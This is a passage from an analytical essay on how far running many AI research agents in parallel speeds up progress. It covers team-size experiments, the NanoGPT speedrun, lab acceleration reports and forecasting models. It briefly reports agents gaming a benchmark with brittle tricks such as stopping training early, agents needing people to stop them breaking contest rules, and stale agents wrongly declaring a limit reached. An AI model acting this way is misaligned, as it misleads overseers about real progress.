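Every team has to do the same increasingly difficult work, so β affects them all equally and drops out of the comparison. On pandoc, 8 agents first exceeded 30 per cent at the 90-minute checkpoint, 32 agents at 60 minutes and 128 agents at 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. This estimate is crude because the checkpoints are far apart and only about half of the 128 agents had started by 30 minutes.

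λ may well be lower for discovery, because rebuilding known software is unusually easy to split up. The agents know that a working program exists, and they can check any part of their own version by giving the original the same input. Many of pandoc's features are separate, so an agent that gets one document format right raises the score even if the others fail. Pandoc's code is also public, and the model has very probably seen it in training. Researchers looking for a better way to train AI have no finished version to compare with.

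### How much the agents' ideas overlap

Si, Yang and Hashimoto had already found extensive duplication in their 2024 paper, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose 4,000 ideas on each of seven research topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Yet expert reviewers rated the selected AI ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents, mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3, discuss a topic and then write one research proposal per group. They repeated this 50 times for each of 20 topics and measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. Fifty identical proposals score 1, and fifty with nothing in common score 50. Two proposals score 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5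 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1.22 if it is 0.9.

The Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, mostly because the score was divided by more agents. The total score, which measures a group's variety, rose slightly from about 3.1 to 3.3. If it had not changed, the score per agent would have fallen to 0.44. The four extra agents therefore added almost no variety. Each group produced one proposal regardless of its size, so the result is weak evidence about what seven agents would propose if each worked alone.

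Giving the copies different roles did not reliably make their proposals more varied. In a separate comparison of five kinds of group, experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, scoring 4.65 on the Vendi score, a measure of variety. Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08, although their proposals got somewhat lower marks for quality. This counts against Singer and Garzino Demo's suggestion that a single model can provide the benefits of diversity if its copies are given varied perspectives. The way the groups talked also mattered. When all members spoke as equals, groups of senior researchers produced more varied proposals than groups of juniors. Groups also started with more variety if their members wrote down ideas before reading anyone else's.

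Overlap wastes more work once agents start carrying out their ideas. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined logs from CORAL, a system in which parallel agents choose their own experiments and share notes. Two agents rewriting a program in assembly language built the same feature from the same starting version and got the same score. They then overlapped on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it.

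Zhang and colleagues built a system that avoids this by adding an "Advisor", an agent that reads a summary of all the results and gives each worker a specific experiment. To measure how much the assignments helped, they saved the system's state partway through a run and continued from there with and without assignments. In one task, the agents had to speed up a kernel, a small program for a simulated processor. Without assignments, progress over the next stretch of work was 11 per cent lower from one saved point and 46 per cent lower from another. On the assembly-language task, it was 84 and 53 per cent lower. The Advisor used less than 0.6 per cent of the token budget (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

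### More agents on the same budget

A laboratory with a fixed budget can run one agent for a long time or many agents for a short time. Zhang and colleagues compared these options with GPT-5.5 by giving teams of different sizes the same number of tokens. Besides the kernel, they used four large programming tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language.

| Workers | Kernel run time in clock cycles (lower is better) | Hours taken | Average score on four programming tasks | Average hours taken |
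|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 41.2 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 44.5 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 46.1 | 8.5 |

On the kernel, 15 workers reached the same result as one worker in 1/6.6 of the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.7. They used up their tokens only 6.6 times as fast as one worker, perhaps because they had to wait for one another or for test results. Duplicated work does not seem to explain why the speedup was less than 15-fold. Every team had the same number of tokens, so if the 15 workers had wasted many of theirs on duplication, they would have ended with a slower kernel.

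Larger teams did waste effort early on. After a quarter of the tokens, the single worker had cut the cycle count to 1,151, while the team of 15 had cut it only to 1,325. All four teams may also have ended at similar speeds because improvements were running out, although the same system later got down to 1,039 cycles with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The programming scores are harder to interpret because each team size had only one run per task. On a task that involved rewriting software for the language Dart in Haskell, teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 scored 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1. A team of seven is unlikely to be so much worse than a team of three or fifteen, so luck probably explains much of the difference.

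In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) fixed the number of experiments instead of the number of tokens. In their standard team, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose experiments and six run them. The agents criticise one another's proposals, record dead ends and regroup when progress stops. Gao and colleagues compared this team with agents that worked independently and could not see one another's results.

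| Task | Measure | Independent agents | Coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9777 |
| Finding signals between cells | Odds ratio (higher is better) | 0.435 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | Correlation (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Predicting whether drugs block a heart channel | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.867 |

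Coordination helped on the language-model task, where the difference was about eight times the standard deviation between repeated runs. The heart-channel result is much less convincing, because when Gao and colleagues ran the coordinated team three times on that task, it averaged 0.853, the same score as the independent agents.

They also varied the size of the coordinated team.

| Agents | Language model (lower is better) | Heart channel (higher is better) | Protein binding of a coronavirus (higher is better) |
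|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9777 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.9778 | 0.803 | 0.835 |
| 9 | 0.9777 | 0.867 | 0.670 |
| 14 | 0.9821 | 0.843 | 0.506 |

The largest team never performed best. When the number of experiments is limited, extra agents can help only by choosing better experiments, and there was little sign that adding more than a handful of agents improved those choices. This result resembles the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, in which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

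Adding only hardware also had a limited effect. With the same agents on the language-model task, four times as many graphics processors cut the time per experiment from 9.7 minutes to 4.4. The training runs finished sooner, but the agents took just as long to think. A fourfold speedup would have required more agents as well as more processors.

### When agents run out of ideas before the problem does

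If λ is below 1, four agents should achieve less in a quarter of the time than one agent does in the full time. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found the opposite on three of four tasks. They gave one copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a budget of $20 or $40, depending on the task, and divided the same amount among four copies that worked separately. On a programming contest puzzle, the four copies' best score averaged 964,000, compared with 795,000 for the single copy.

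Taken literally, this would put λ above 1. A more likely explanation is that the equation assumes researchers stay equally productive, but these agents did not. The single agents began with edits of around 100 lines but were soon changing only a few lines at a time. On the kernel task, 70 per cent of their turns, which used two thirds of the money, produced no new version. In almost all of those turns, the agent simply wrote that it had reached a plateau. One agent stuck at 1,710 cycles wrote that this was the practical limit, but a team on the same budget later reached 1,077.

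That team of four agents could see one another's solutions. Three times during the run, Tan and colleagues erased everything except the best solution, and all four agents started again from it with no memory of earlier attempts. This team had the best average result on all four tasks.

In a more direct comparison on the contest puzzle, Tan and colleagues took runs that had stopped improving and gave each agent 30 more attempts, either with its memory intact or after a fresh start.

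| Team | Gain with memory intact | Gain after a fresh start | Cost of the fresh-start attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| 4 separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| 4 agents that see one another's work | 1.4% | 9.2% | $15.32 |

After a fresh start, four separate agents gained about 1.6 times as much as one agent did with the same number of attempts each, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.3. When the agents could see one another's work, they gained twice as much as one agent, for a λ of about 0.5. With memories intact, extra agents made almost no difference, which corresponds to a λ close to zero. These estimates are rough because each comparison had three runs with widely varying results, and the single agent started from a lower score, where improvements were probably easier to find.

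Stale agents also distort estimates of β. An outsider who watched the agent at 1,710 cycles would have concluded that ideas had become extremely hard to find, when the agent had mostly stopped looking. But some of the slowdown was real. On the contest puzzle, the first, second and third fresh starts were followed by gains of 11.2, 4.8 and 1.7 per cent. Progress also slowed in Zhang and colleagues' system, where workers start every trial without memory of earlier conversations. With three workers, the first 250 million tokens brought the kernel down to about 1,149 cycles, and the next 750 million only to 1,112.

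### What variety adds

Copies of one model can differ more than one might expect. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on a grid puzzle with the same instructions. The runs levelled off at scores between 68 and 100, and large gaps remained even after much more computing. When the researchers mapped the solutions by how similarly they worked, the eight runs fell into five regions. Most runs settled early in one region and then refined their solutions.

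Chance therefore gives copies some of the variety that different people would bring, but probably not an unlimited amount. If the model chose evenly among seven regions, eight runs would be expected to land in about five of them, and even a thousand runs would land in no more than seven. These figures are only illustrative, because the number of regions depends on where the mapping method places the boundaries.

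Cai and colleagues used this variety in a method called fork-and-flush. Four copies start separately, and the best one continues alone. At one third and two thirds of the computing budget, its work goes to four new copies with empty memories, and again only the best continues. Cai and colleagues compared this method with two others on 13 research and engineering tasks, mostly using GPT-5.6-terra and giving each method the same amount of computing. With each task's scores scaled from 0 to 1, a single long run averaged 0.47, the best of four shorter runs 0.54, and fork-and-flush 0.78.

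Each part of the method also helped on its own in tests on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the memory raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, splitting into four raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The method had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking problem on which the single long run did best, at 155 compared with 145, so a long uninterrupted run evidently works better for some problems.

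Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, directly manipulated how varied AI agents' ideas were. They used MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning contests in which an agent earns a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entrants. Agents built on DeepSeek R1 had 24 hours for each of 22 contests. In the normal version, the researchers asked the agents for different ideas, starting with simple ones and moving on to more complex ones. In the other version, they asked for similar ideas.

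When agents were told to produce similar ideas, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another. About half of the fall came from two contests that involved converting written text into the words a person would say aloud. In those contests, these agents kept trying to use a language model called T5 and running out of time. Agents with more varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried methods that worked.

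Variety helped in this experiment partly because an agent that failed to program one idea could still succeed with a different one. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents get better at writing code, and expect variety to become more useful for exploring possible solutions. They also compared six models across 11,000 runs and found that agents with more varied ideas won more medals. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the models with more varied ideas may have been better at everything.

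A group of researchers also needs variety to notice when a result depends on the method. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same ten years of stock-market data and the same six questions. One question was whether daily trading volume in a large fund had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars, and most found that it grew by about 6 per cent a year. The other sixty counted shares, and most found that volume fell by about 5 per cent a year. Both answers are defensible, because the fund's price had roughly doubled, so the dollar value of trading could rise while fewer shares changed hands.

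The agents varied much less in their statistical approach. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend. In an earlier study of 164 human teams, 35 per cent fitted such a trend and 58 per cent calculated changes from one period to the next, which none of the agents did. The human teams had different data and mostly different questions, and the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged them to fit a trend. But if the difference is real, a laboratory could have run thousands more of these agents without discovering that the choice of approach mattered.

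Adding a second model brought variety that adding more copies of the same model had not. Of the 150 agents, 100 were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. When asked whether the market had become more efficient, 87 per cent of the Sonnet copies used autocorrelation as their type of measure, while all 50 Opus copies used the variance ratio. This supports Singer and Garzino Demo's expectation that different models differ more than copies with different instructions, even though the same company made both models.

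Gao and Xiao then let the agents learn from one another. Written criticism from other agents changed many individual answers but did not bring them closer together. Reading the five top-rated papers had a much stronger effect. On the question about volume, 78 of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. The agents seem to have copied whichever paper caught their attention, without working out which measure suited the question.

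Sharing solutions helped Tan and colleagues' agents, probably because an automatic judge scored every solution, which kept bad ideas from spreading far. The market questions had no such judge. In much of AI research, tests can show which of two methods is better, so sharing should usually help. Sharing is riskier for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where feedback may take months.

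### Separating overlap from rising difficulty

These experiments held different things fixed, so their results do not all bear on the same parameter.

| Experiment | Total computing fixed? | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 1 to 1,024 agents | No, each team had six hours | λ from times to the same score; final scores mix λ and difficulty |
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 4,000 ideas per topic | No | Overlap between ideas, which is part of λ |
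| Chen and colleagues, groups of 3 to 7 | No | Variety of proposals; neither λ nor difficulty |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1 to 15 workers | Yes, in tokens | Both; λ only where teams reached the same result |
| Gao and colleagues, independent or coordinated agents and teams of 2 to 14 | Experiments roughly matched, tokens not | Overlap and choice of experiments; no separate λ or difficulty |
| Tan and colleagues, full runs | Yes, in dollars | Both, mixed with loss of productivity |
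| Tan and colleagues, 30 more attempts | No, attempts per agent fixed | λ, roughly |
| Cai and colleagues, one run or several | Yes | Both, mixed with loss of productivity |
| Audran-Reiss and colleagues, varied or similar ideas | Yes, in hours | Cost of overlap between one agent's ideas |
| Gao and Xiao, 150 analyses | No, up to $20 per agent | Variety of methods; neither λ nor difficulty |

Three of the experiments allow a rough calculation of λ, and the values range from 0.3 to 0.7. These experiments used different tasks and models and at most 128 agents, so the values are a poor guide to what a million copies could do.

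Trammell's proposed test, with teams of different sizes working on the same problem for a fixed period, could separate overlap from rising difficulty if the experimenters also recorded each team's progress throughout. Suppose the problem is to make an AI model run faster on fixed hardware. If one agent takes 24 hours to double the speed and ten agents take 6 hours, the larger team is four times as fast:

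λ = log 4 / log 10 = 0.60

Each team's own record would then give β, since each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. If the ten agents need 9 hours for the second doubling, after 6 hours for the first, it took 1.5 times as long:

β = log 1.5 / log 2 = 0.58

The ratio r would be 1.03, just above the threshold for acceleration. If the second doubling took 10 hours instead of 9, β would be 0.74 and r would fall to 0.81. The experiment would therefore need many runs, especially since identical agents can level off at very different scores. Testing larger teams could also reveal Trammell's ceiling on parallel work.

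Agents that lose productivity during a run would still make β look too high. To correct for this, the experimenters could save the state of the work after each doubling and give it to fresh agents. The slowdown would be due to the problem getting harder if the fresh agents took as long as the old ones to reach the next doubling, and due to the old agents' lost productivity if the fresh ones were much faster.

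Zhan and colleagues already have most of what this requires, including software that can run 1,024 agents for a fixed six hours. They would need to replace pandoc with an unsolved problem, start all the agents at once, and run each team size several times.

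## Records of AI research in laboratories and public contests

Experiments with teams of agents last hours or days and use problems chosen for the experiment. AI researchers have now also done enough real work that we can ask whether progress sped up once there were many of them. The best public record comes from a contest to train small language models. AI companies have more informative records but publish only parts of them.

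### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters in the least time. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 processors, and training ends when the model predicts unseen web text to a set standard. The code is public, so each record can build on the one before.

METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones. That early invention was Muon, a method of updating a model's parameters that developers later used in far larger models such as Kimi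 K2.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but the same is true of many recent human records, and four cases are too few for a comparison. The contest records only successes, so nobody knows how many failed attempts the agents made or how much help they had.

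### What a 1 per cent improvement costs

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work each improvement had taken, so that it could compare people with agents. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records, which together gave a speedup of 9.8 per cent. An AI judge estimated the effort behind the other records from their code, and METR scaled these estimates up because the judge's estimates for the six records had been too low. METR arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent of speedup, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

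The first $50,000 or so of contestants' labour made training about 14 times as fast, but the next $200,000 made it 2.3 times as fast. A 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200 in the first period because contestants were mostly using ideas from research that other people had already paid for.

Within the second period, the effort needed for a 1 per cent gain in speed hardly changed, although training speed roughly doubled. METR says this implies a β close to zero, but doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The two contributors said that good ideas had become scarcer while their own tools and intuition had improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, ideas did get harder to find, but the contributors' better tools and intuition hid the effect. The estimate is also weak because the AI judge's guesses poorly matched the contributors' own figures.

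Ability mattered a great deal in the contest. By April 2026, the top 10 of its 38 contributors had produced 90 per cent of the total speedup.

### When people become the better buy

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. Each agent worked alone for up to five days with 32 processors. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only at budgets below this horizon.

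Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 per cent for its whole budget. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, people would have achieved about 4 per cent with $10,000.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

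| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort because it left out background reading and discussion, and a higher estimate would favour the agents. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of the agents' changes, which accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", although one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way to load data, was the kind of improvement that people often make.

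Running two copies of an agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 may not double the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, leaving none for a second identical agent. A person or a better model can reach higher. METR did not run several copies together, but the agents' gains levelled off, as expected under this explanation. The agents spent most of the money on experiments, which they probably ran inefficiently. Better tools could therefore produce the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that they would make the gains much larger.

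### How far agents depend on human ideas

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran agents on another track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimiser (the method that updates the model's parameters) and a few related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. The one built on Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and the one built on GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

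Both agents could read code that other contestants had posted, and they relied on it. Several of the main ingredients of Claude's record came from one contestant's public submissions. Claude found the first of these submissions only because the researchers had restarted it, which prompted it to check for new ones. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart them or stop them from breaking the rules.

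During the first run, the two agents shared their best ideas in writing. The GPT-5.5 agent had got down to 3,296 steps before the exchange and reached 3,205 after it. It might have improved anyway, but this is what one would expect if a model from another developer can contribute knowledge that another copy of the same model cannot.

In August Prime Intellect repeated the test on a larger scale and without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models. The runs started from 3,290 steps. By then the human record had fallen to 2,600.

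| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Days to reach it | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

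Fable 5 rediscovered most of what the human contestants had achieved, far more than earlier models had. In a similar test by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, agents recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, all of which resembled published ones. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was due to the contest or to a real limit of the models.

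The models differed mainly in how well they experimented. Weaker ones dropped an idea after a single noisy test or mistook their own programming errors for flaws in the idea. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the method had changed. The ranking stayed much the same when Prime Intellect gave every model an equal number of experiments, so the best models did not win merely by running more.

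More copies of a weak model would have been a poor substitute for a better one. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If results follow a bell curve with that spread, the best of 1,000 separate copies would need about 155 fewer steps than the average copy. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 after 24 hours was larger, at 224 steps. This rough calculation ignores what copies could gain by sharing results, but it supports Tadepalli's objection to treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one.

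### How much of the work AI does

AI companies use far more AI labour than the speedrun does. Chan and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

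The second figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Anthropic rated its work on a six-level scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages. The 26 per cent is work at the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area had reached the top level, where AI works entirely alone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-produced work.

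OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead compares the working time of AI agents with that of people. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the human one. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures.

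None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Suppose a company's programmers used to write 100 lines of code a day. If AI now writes 80 of the 100, the company produces no more code than before. If the programmers still write 100 and AI adds 400, AI's share is also 80 per cent, but the company produces five times as much code.

The 26 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. If AI instantly did 26 hours of a 100-hour project, the other 74 hours would remain and the project would finish 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be larger if AI also helped with the rest of the work, and zero if the agents were doing extra tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

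### From more code to faster progress

The total amount of code is more informative than AI's share of it. Anthropic reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code as before. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa calculates what this would mean if coding had previously taken half of researchers' time. Under one standard assumption about how coding combines with other work, each researcher's output rises by:

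8^0.5 = 2.83

The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusions.

More productive researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor either, because they also need experiments and may duplicate one another's work. Anthropic's staff estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. The company thought that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too pessimistic and gives a guess of about 5 times. If progress rises as a power of productivity, Anthropic's view implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood's about 0.43, though neither figure is a measurement. This exponent works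 much like λ when experiment compute is fixed.

A randomised comparison of people working with and without AI would be better evidence than a survey. METR ran such a comparison with software developers, but reported in February 2026 that the results had become unreliable. The developers and tasks that dropped out may have been the ones AI helped most.

### Has progress sped up?

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9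 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. Most of the gain came from AI helping people, not from agents working by themselves. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

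This is good evidence that a large supply of AI labour has sped up research at one company. The size of the speedup is less certain. Lorica notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, at which AI may be improving unusually fast. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

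Anthropic's view is similar. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

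Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, before AI systems did much research. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. But a new technique of similar importance could explain part of the recent acceleration, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

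Employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that were accurate and progress had only doubled, the exponent linking productivity to progress would be about 0.28, between Anthropic's figure and Redwood's. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the 12 comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

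A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. Anthropic has been adding AI researchers quickly, partly by buying more hardware, and any λ above zero would make progress faster while their number rises steeply. Learning about r requires knowing whether progress keeps accelerating when the additional researchers come only from better software. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

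### Thousands of separate problems

Each record in the speedrun starts from the last one, so contestants compete to find the next improvement to a single program. Mathematics has many problems that researchers can work on separately. Suppose a laboratory divides 4,000 unsolved problems among copies of a model, and the copies make progress on 400.

With another 4,000 problems of similar difficulty and twice as many copies, the laboratory could expect about 400 more results in the same time. That corresponds to a λ of 1, because copies working on different problems don't duplicate each other's work. Even if the copies all think alike and overlook the same idea, the laboratory loses only the results that require it.

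Running the same model again on the 3,600 problems it had failed to advance would probably produce much less. The laboratory would need a better model or a different approach to make progress on many of them. The supply of fresh problems also matters. An AI company can give copies separate work when it has thousands of bugs to fix or training exercises to write, but all the improvements to its next model have to work together.

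Mathematics also has an unusually reliable way to identify good results, because a proof checker can reject a false proof however convincing it looks. Much research has no such test. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports how six models did on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

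A laboratory can make up for weak attempts by running many copies and keeping the best result, but only if it can tell which result is best. It can use a clock for the speedrun and proof checkers for mathematics. For work like Epoch AI's, people would still have to choose, and this would take them longer as the number of copies grew.

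## Expert surveys and forecasting models

Choosing which results to build on and which experiments to run takes research taste. Nobody has measured how much faster a laboratory would progress with better taste, so forecasters ask researchers to estimate it. They put the estimates into an equation for progress and run simulations like Tadepalli's. The resulting percentages depend on both the estimates and the range the forecasters choose for each input.

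Asking experts directly for the final answer has worked poorly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AI that matches people was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Splitting the question into parts still requires guesses, but it shows which guess the answer depends on.

### What researchers think would limit them

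Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would give the company 900 times as much labour, while its computing power would keep growing only at its recent rate.

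Their estimates of the speedup in AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Most said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for hardware, so more thinking would not produce an enormous speedup.

They disagreed about how much choosing better experiments could help. One argued that many people already select experiments well, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the AI copies might find more of those. Small experiments would gain the most, because most of the work in them is writing the code. But some methods work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

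The estimates also depended on how the interviewers asked. When they asked for the total speedup, the geometric mean of the answers was 5. When they asked about each source of speedup separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, it was 14. People may forget some sources when they give a single total, or count the same gain twice when they go through a list. Five people are too few to show which happened, especially since the interviewers found them through their own contacts and think these five probably expect faster progress than most researchers do.

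### More coders or better taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, separates the labour of coding from the skill of choosing experiments. Its AI Futures Model uses this version of the idea production function:

dA/dt = T X A^(1−β)

T is the average research taste in the laboratory. X is the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Together, T and X replace L^λ.

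The model uses an exponent of about 0.5 for parallel returns to coding labour, so having a hundred times as many coding copies has the same effect as making each original coder ten times as fast (100^0.5 = 10). The need for experiment compute reduces the gain further. The model's central value for the elasticity of substitution between coding labour and compute is about 0.87. Because this is below 1, compute eventually limits how much can be gained by adding coding labour.

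The next table shows the effect if coding and compute start out equally important, an assumption made here only for illustration.

| Coding copies | Coding labour after parallel returns | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 6.7 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 13 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 88 times |

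The forecasters are very unsure about the last row. Their 90 per cent range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. At the low end, even unlimited coders would only double the pace.

Taste has neither limit, because it multiplies the value of every experiment. In the model, taste is lognormally distributed among people, and the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times the median, the figure used in the earlier comparison of copied stars with varied people. If everyone in a laboratory went from median taste to the 99.9th percentile, research effort would rise 3.7-fold without more staff or hardware. To get the same gain from coders alone, the laboratory would need about 14 times as many if compute were not a constraint, and about 370 times as many under the assumptions of the table.

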